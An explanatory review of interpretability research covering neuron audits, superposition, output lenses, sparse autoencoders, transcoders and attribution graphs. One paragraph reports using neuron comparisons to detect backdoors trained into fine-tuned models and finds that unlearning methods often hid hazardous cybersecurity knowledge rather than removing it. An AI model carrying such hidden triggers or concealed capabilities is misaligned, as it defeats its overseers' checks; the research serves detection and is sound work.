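A circuit for one task shows little about the typical neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

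The figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata notes that it changes with the cut-off for weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, so a lower cut-off makes its job look broader. The tools can also mislead. A neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have some unrelated jobs, but it was often responding to places where the next word would be "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. When he examined small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, Cammarata put the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97 per cent.

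He presents these numbers as a rough guide from preliminary audits. This caution is warranted because an auditor who expects a common theme can often find one, and no outside group has yet published a check of the 90 per cent figure. Christopher Potts, one of the developers of causal abstraction, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

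Three weeks later, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with measurements that rely less on anyone's judgement of what belongs together. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single large MLP in a layer with many small ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the others to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 per cent.

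If the loss was 2.0 beforehand, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6 per cent less probability. Such a small increase after dropping 92 per cent of these activations suggests that researchers can concentrate on a neuron's strongest responses. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range.

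To find out what each neuron does in those cases, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the resulting small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

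Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in ordinary language, and gave the descriptions to a judge model. The judge could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It could also simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the model in place of the ablated neuron repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions also guided the writing of new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

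The repair test is the most informative of these because it measures whether a description captures what the rest of the model uses. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive because the alternative passages were random text. A vague label such as "places in the American West" might distinguish a Colorado passage from random text almost as well as a precise label. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

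### Whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons

If most neurons have one main job, the reason for abandoning them as units of explanation should be reexamined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the superposition hypothesis, but the best-known examples of superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Cammarata, who helped find those examples, now believes that he and his co-workers misread them.

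In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read out. When Cammarata returned to the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure this would require. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars, which he now attributes to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars.

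He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. This raised the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several specific ones, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

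Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. This explanation predicts that the things a neuron responds to will have some connection, whereas superposition allows a network to combine any concepts that rarely interfere. Researchers can check the prediction by following neurons through training. Even if it holds up, they couldn't tell from a neuron's history which of these things it is responding to at a given moment.

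The dispute is partly about superposition and polysemanticity, two properties that researchers often confuse. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network representing, in linear form, more features than its activations have dimensions. A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the small "p and q" network described earlier, each neuron responded to both variables, although there were only as many variables as neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition, which can also occur elsewhere in a network where some neurons each respond to a single feature.

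Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that superposition occurs in the residual stream instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap heavily. The MLP layers have more room, and Linsefors argues that superposition there as well would create too much interference, which the network would probably gain little by correcting. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and those who train autoencoders on the residual stream could still be right that its features need to be separated.

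His own evidence against superposition is strongest for InceptionV1. It removes some famous examples without showing that language models avoid the phenomenon.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Most earlier studies labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) look instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron's output vector, w_out, is fixed, so they only need to find how that one vector affects the model's later output. They use the Jacobian lens (J-lens) from Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

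The lens starts from a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect to a first approximation. Computed for a single prompt, it would mix the vector's general tendency with its use in that particular text. The lens therefore averages over 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of positions in which t′ is the same as t or later:

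J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

This gives one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer ℓ. To read a vector v, a researcher multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the model's final normalisation, and converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that v tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text. For a neuron, v is w_out for the positive pole and −w_out for the negative one.

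Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it can help to consider what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. It is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the token "John". It looks polysemantic if judged only by those inputs, and the automatic description of when it fires does not mention "John". The neuron adds the token through its negative pole, since its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

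Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their estimate concerns neurons' outputs, so it is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. It also relies on a less demanding idea of a concept, in which a shared name is enough. The label "John" covers both the hacking tool and the evangelist, so it would not tell an auditor which of them the model was processing.

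The lens may also miss some second concepts because it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace some of the noise to token positions with erratic gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings.

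Another objection to neurons is that each layer might use its own coordinates, so a vector that means "John" in layer 28 might mean something else in layer 20. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A further objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it.

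The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons on safety tasks. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, without labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. When added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, their output vectors worked about as well as trained steering vectors.

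Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped auditors find behaviours deliberately trained into the model, such as backdoors, which are set off by a trigger. In models that were supposed to have "unlearned" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Neurons are easy to compare in this way because fine-tuning leaves them in place, so neuron 2,760 in one model has an obvious counterpart in the other.

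*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about assigning a vector one fixed meaning. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. A neuron adds its vector at many strengths and alongside many others, so its effect could change in similar ways. The J-lens would not reveal this, since it averages the effects of small changes. But Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and his experiments don't show how often real neurons do.

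### More neurons per token in larger models

The results of Tigges and colleagues on how few activations matter come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, posted by the group inneratom-ai (2026), reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP, and six were mixtures of experts. The group allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

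The share fell as models got larger in all four dense families, but the number of neurons rose in every family. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest.

| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
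| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both trends can hold because larger models have many more neurons. The total grows 36-fold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, while the share needed drops by less than half.

These numbers are far larger than the 200 or so neurons in the subject-verb circuits because the loss test requires the neurons to preserve more. A subject-verb circuit has to preserve only one contrast, such as "are" against "is", and mean ablation supplies everything the sentences have in common. In the loss test, the remaining neurons have to preserve the model's whole prediction, on any text, with the discarded neurons set to zero. Explaining one choice may therefore take only a few hundred neurons, but a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 would involve hundreds of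 thousands. Even if all of them had clear labels, we would still need to explain how they combine.

inneratom-ai also questions the figure of 320 neurons out of 4,096. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule from about 8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the active neurons together gives 12 per cent, which is still lower than in any of the Gemma 3 models.

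Neurons in experts may also be less selective than they appear. A router sends each expert only some tokens, so a neuron may seem to specialise because it never receives the others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not apply there. It plans to test Cammarata's 90 per cent claim next.

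Other critics doubt that interpreting individual neurons is enough to understand a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an alignment theory non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*). He thought Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the field's overall outlook. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

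### The part that attention plays

Neurons belong to the MLP layers, so even a complete account of them would leave out attention, which holds about a fifth of the weights in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Even the subject-verb circuits depend on attention. Arora and colleagues ablated only MLP neurons in those tests, so every attention head kept working normally, and RelP treats each head's attention weights as given. The circuit can show that a neuron responded to a plural subject several words back, but not why a head attended to that subject.

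For some tasks, attention heads carry out most of the computation that needs explaining. The circuit for the Mary and John sentence consists entirely of attention heads, so a list of neurons would leave out nearly all of the procedure. Attention also has no obvious counterpart to the neuron, since a head's output has no preferred axes either. Researchers who want units for the whole model therefore need other units besides neurons.

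## Learned features and replacement models

Researchers train a second network to find units outside the MLP layers, and often inside them. This network re-expresses the model's activations as features, and researchers then study how those features affect one another. Unlike neurons, learned features are not part of the original model, so researchers have to show that the features correspond to something the model uses.

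### Why not make the neurons cleaner?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which have no obvious common theme.

They first tried to prevent such mixtures by training models in which few neurons could be active at once. Even when only one could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, individual neurons still mixed concepts. They explain this with a small example. Suppose four contexts, A, B, C and D, are equally common, each is followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but can at best give each of the other three tokens a probability of one third in the remaining contexts, so its average loss is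 ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model gives two tokens a probability of one half each in every context, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because its loss is lower.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that this approach could not give them neurons that each represent one concept. They left the model unchanged and trained a second network to separate the concepts. That network is trained to reproduce the model's activations instead of predicting tokens, so its training doesn't reward merging concepts in the same way.

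### The sparse autoencoder

The separate network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder reads an activation vector x and computes an activation for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights W_e, the directions d and the constant vectors b_d and b_e to minimise

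L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. λ sets the penalty's strength. Each direction has length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long vectors.

In the earlier superposition example, the three directions 120 degrees apart are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE's encoder and decoder both use these vectors, the constants are zero and λ is 0.1. If only concept 2 is present, with strength 2, the two neurons' activations are x = (−1, 1.73). The encoder's dot products with x are −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU leaves f = (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2d₂, which equals x. Although both neurons are active, the only active SAE feature is the one for concept 2, which is correct. The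 loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

If concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 2, then x = (1, 1.73), and the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. The SAE activates the right two features, but at half their true strength, because the two directions partly cancel each other. The reconstruction error is 1, and the loss rises to 1.2. An SAE can recover more concepts than there are neurons, but it is most accurate when few of them occur together.

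The penalty also tends to make SAEs of this kind slightly underestimate how active their features are. In the first case, an activation of 1.95 instead of 2 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

### From one layer to production models

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They found features that were much easier to interpret than the model's neurons, including some that did not correspond to any neuron. Some of the SAE's features stopped activating during training, so the researchers periodically reset them to match inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

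According to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath write that the production models studied included Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Sparse autoencoders have since had poor results on some practical tasks.

### Transcoders

An SAE shows which concepts are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computes one from another. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through thousands of neurons, and the effect of each neuron depends on what else is active. A researcher who found that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt would still not know whether Polish surnames always activate the later feature, or whether English surnames also do.

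Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by changing what the second network has to reproduce. A transcoder reads the vector that enters an MLP layer and predicts the vector that comes out:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

A transcoder's loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty on its feature activations z. It imitates the MLP layer's computation with more units, few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream.

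This makes connections between features easy to compute. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If the activation is 3 and the dot product is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. The activation changes from prompt to prompt, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so researchers can use it to study a connection without choosing any examples. A similar calculation scored one early feature in GPT-2 small against every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "kowski", "owsky", "chenko", "zyk" and "oglu", which are surname endings, mostly from Polish and other European names.

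Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features from a 410-million-parameter model without knowing which were which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, so transcoders' advantage in tracing computations did not seem to make their features harder to interpret. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also did at least as well as SAEs at balancing sparsity against fidelity to the original model.

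### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat a concept in one layer after another, and ordinary per-layer transcoders reproduce each repetition as a separate feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) produced a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

Their cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, merges such chains. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

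a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here ŷ^ℓ is the estimate of layer ℓ's MLP output. JumpReLU keeps activations above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. To estimate layer 3's MLP output, for example, the CLT adds up the contributions of features in layers 1, 2 and 3. Training minimises the total reconstruction error across all layers plus a sparsity penalty that levels off for strongly active features. In the Copenhagen example, the CLT replaced the seven-step chain with features in layer 1.

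A replacement model uses these estimates in place of every MLP output and computes attention as usual. On a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, using per-layer transcoders on prompts about how agents handle memories. These figures don't show which replacement is better, because the models and prompts were so different and agreement depends heavily on how hard the next token is to predict.

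Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with a baseline that keeps only the model's most active neurons. Both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed it on sparsity, reconstruction and automated ratings of interpretability. But Arora and colleagues later used a better attribution rule to find neuron circuits as small as SAE feature circuits, so learned features may have less of an advantage for circuits than for single units.

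### Building an attribution graph

A replacement that disagrees with the original on half of a set of prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one answer. Researchers therefore correct it for the prompt they want to explain. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
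2. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the original output minus the reconstruction. If one entry of the output was 5.0 and the reconstruction gives 4.2, the error term adds 0.8. The corrected model now gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on this prompt.
4. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their recorded values. Every path from one feature's output to another feature's input is then linear.
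5. They make a node for each token embedding, active feature, error term and likely output token. The edge from s to t has the value a_s × w_(s→t), where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) adds up all the linear paths between them. One backward pass from a node gives all the edges that lead into it.
6. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer and the edges that carry about 98 per cent of what is left. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.
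7. They read the texts that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes".
8. They change the features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

Because of the freezing in step 4, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature gets 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.8 from a "state" feature, −0.3 from a feature for another city and 0.5 from error terms, for a total of 4.0. Researchers can attribute three quarters of this total to the "Dallas" feature, but they can't interpret the 0.5 from error terms.

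Pruning also has to account for indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, A² holds the influence of two-step paths, A³ that of three-step paths, and so on. They add these together:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The row of B for the answer gives every other node's total influence on it. Long prompts can involve too many features to trace, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces only the 7,500 most influential.

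Researchers do most of the grouping in step 7 by hand. A supernode for the word "digital" might combine features for different spellings and contexts, because those differences matter little if the model only needs the first letter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping by comparing how features respond to several prompts. It then tests each labelled group against random sets with the same number of features in each layer, since changing many features at once could disrupt an answer regardless of what they represent.

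### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

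In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which promote a group labelled "say Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate another group, "say a capital", which also promotes "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running any interventions. They then inhibited one group at a time in the original model by setting the group's features to negative multiples of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

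They also built a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a "California" group where "Texas" had been. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than inhibition alone, because simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. Similar swaps with places that were not US states also worked, but some needed larger changes to the features. Arora and colleagues later found neurons with similar roles in Llama, so the two-step account doesn't rest only on features from one transcoder.

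The method can also correct a wrong guess. Lindsey and colleagues studied a poem in which Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to pick a rhyme only when it reached the last word, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the probability of the last word only when they did so at the line break. With causal abstraction, researchers would have needed to think of planning before they could test for it, but here they found the plan while expecting something else. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They present their examples as successes, and say that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

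### Scoring a graph

Because error terms make the corrected model match the original exactly, the match doesn't measure how much the features explain. Researchers use two scores for that. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from the input tokens to the answer that run entirely through features. It defines the completeness score as the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged over all nodes with more weight on those that influence the answer more.

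Suppose a graph has a single feature. The answer gets 80 per cent of its input from this feature and 20 per cent from an error term. The feature gets 75 per cent of its input from the prompt's tokens and 25 per cent from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score gives the answer a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8 = 0.78. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to a path that starts in an error term and later passes through a feature.

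The difference matters when researchers compare transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a sentence from a patent document, "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone":

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two are almost equally complete, but the per-layer version has longer chains, and each extra step can introduce another error term. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

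Matching the model's output more closely doesn't always produce a better graph. In the joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced, researchers fine-tuned per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

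### Does the replacement compute the same way?

Both scores measure influence inside the corrected replacement, so even if they were perfect, the original model could reach its answer in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data could still have learned a different function, and that this would show only on unfamiliar inputs. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that people can mistake the abstractions in such surrogates for the model's own.

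Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also risk being unfaithful because they merge steps that the original model may carry out one after another. In the Copenhagen example, per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the CLT's graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, the CLT's shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

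In one of two main tests of their graphs against the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, so a feature with a strong edge usually had a strong effect.

The second test compared how the same change affected later layers in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The effects became less similar in later layers as errors built up, and their sizes diverged even more than their directions. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test. Predictions of a feature's effects a few layers later are therefore fairly reliable, but predictions of more distant effects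 are much less so.

These results also affect how much weight to put on experiments like the Dallas one. A feature in a CLT writes to many layers, so when researchers change it, they hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. With attention frozen, this method almost guarantees that the feature's direct effects will agree with the graph. If A activates B and B activates C in the graph, suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, so the informative test is whether C and the final answer also change. Researchers also tend to choose the layer that gives the largest effect and to push features well beyond zero. The change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" avoids most of these problems because it is a change in the model's actual output. It supports the broad sequence of steps but doesn't confirm each of the graph's many edges.

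Addition shows where the features themselves may mislead. For 36 + 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. It includes "lookup table" features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. This fits the graph, and 8 is also the last digit we would expect if the model had added 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning, with 6 + 6, predicts 92.

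Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Graphs built from transcoders do not seem to recover this structure. The joint report concludes that transcoders can "shatter" a shape into many separate features, because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry. Each graph also covers only one prompt, such as 57 + 39, so researchers need to compare many graphs to learn how the model adds in general.

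### Explaining where attention goes

Like the circuits of neurons, attribution graphs with frozen attention do not show why a head attended to a particular token. For example, one prompt describes happy visits to an Aunt Sally and breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally" earlier in the prompt.

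*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this missing step. Before rescaling, a head's attention score is x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where x_q is the residual stream at the attending position and x_k is the stream at a position it might attend to. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Three features at each position give nine terms, plus terms for biases and errors. Researchers can rank these pairs by size and calculate how much each head contributed to an edge.

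For the Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads first mark "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads match features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, they found that heads matched a "correct answer" feature on the option 1945. They could change the model's choice by weakening that feature there and adding it to another option.

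The extension made edges through MLP layers nonlinear, because Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer to separate the heads' contributions. The method also explains each attention score separately, although how much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores for the others. Researchers still have to inspect the scores to learn why a head did not attend to other positions.

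Other groups have tried to simplify attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues a model's training to make its heads attend to fewer tokens. In ten graphs for GPT-2, the sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90 per cent of the influence between features. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with units that are only occasionally active. Combined with transcoders, these units gave a complete sparse replacement for a two-layer model and a clear graph of how it repeats earlier text, but the model was too limited to show much else. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looks for small subspaces in which a head matches one kind of information, such as a category, between two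 positions.

### Open tools and features that steer

Anthropic's first graphs relied on private models, but outside researchers can now make their own graphs. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, a library that supports open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, along with ready-made cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released another library. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes how Goodfire trained its own transcoders to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. By the time of the joint report, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. These replications confirmed many of Anthropic's findings, and generally found that cross-layer transcoders do better than per-layer ones even with the same number of parameters. The mechanisms they found in small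 models tended to be less interesting than those in Claude.

More recently, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic used connections between features to improve the features' labels (*Circuits Updates – May 2026*). They asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green", since similar texts activated them and both directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect. The first connected to later features for naming colours, and the second to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for green's code instead, inhibiting the second feature did change the answer.

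To find these connections, they started from the fixed weight between two features, the dot product described earlier. Such weights can be misleading because two features that never occur together may still have a large one. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often and how strongly the features were active together:

adjusted weight = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

V_ij is the fixed weight from feature i to feature j, a_i and a_j are their activations, and E is an average over many texts.

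They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would change the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that activated each feature, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words each feature promoted lowered the score only slightly, to 0.446. Activating texts and later connections together gave 0.381, and all three kinds of information gave 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and even the best score is far from 0. Still, the activating texts alone were hardly better than chance for predicting which feature would matter, which is worrying for anyone who labels features by those texts.

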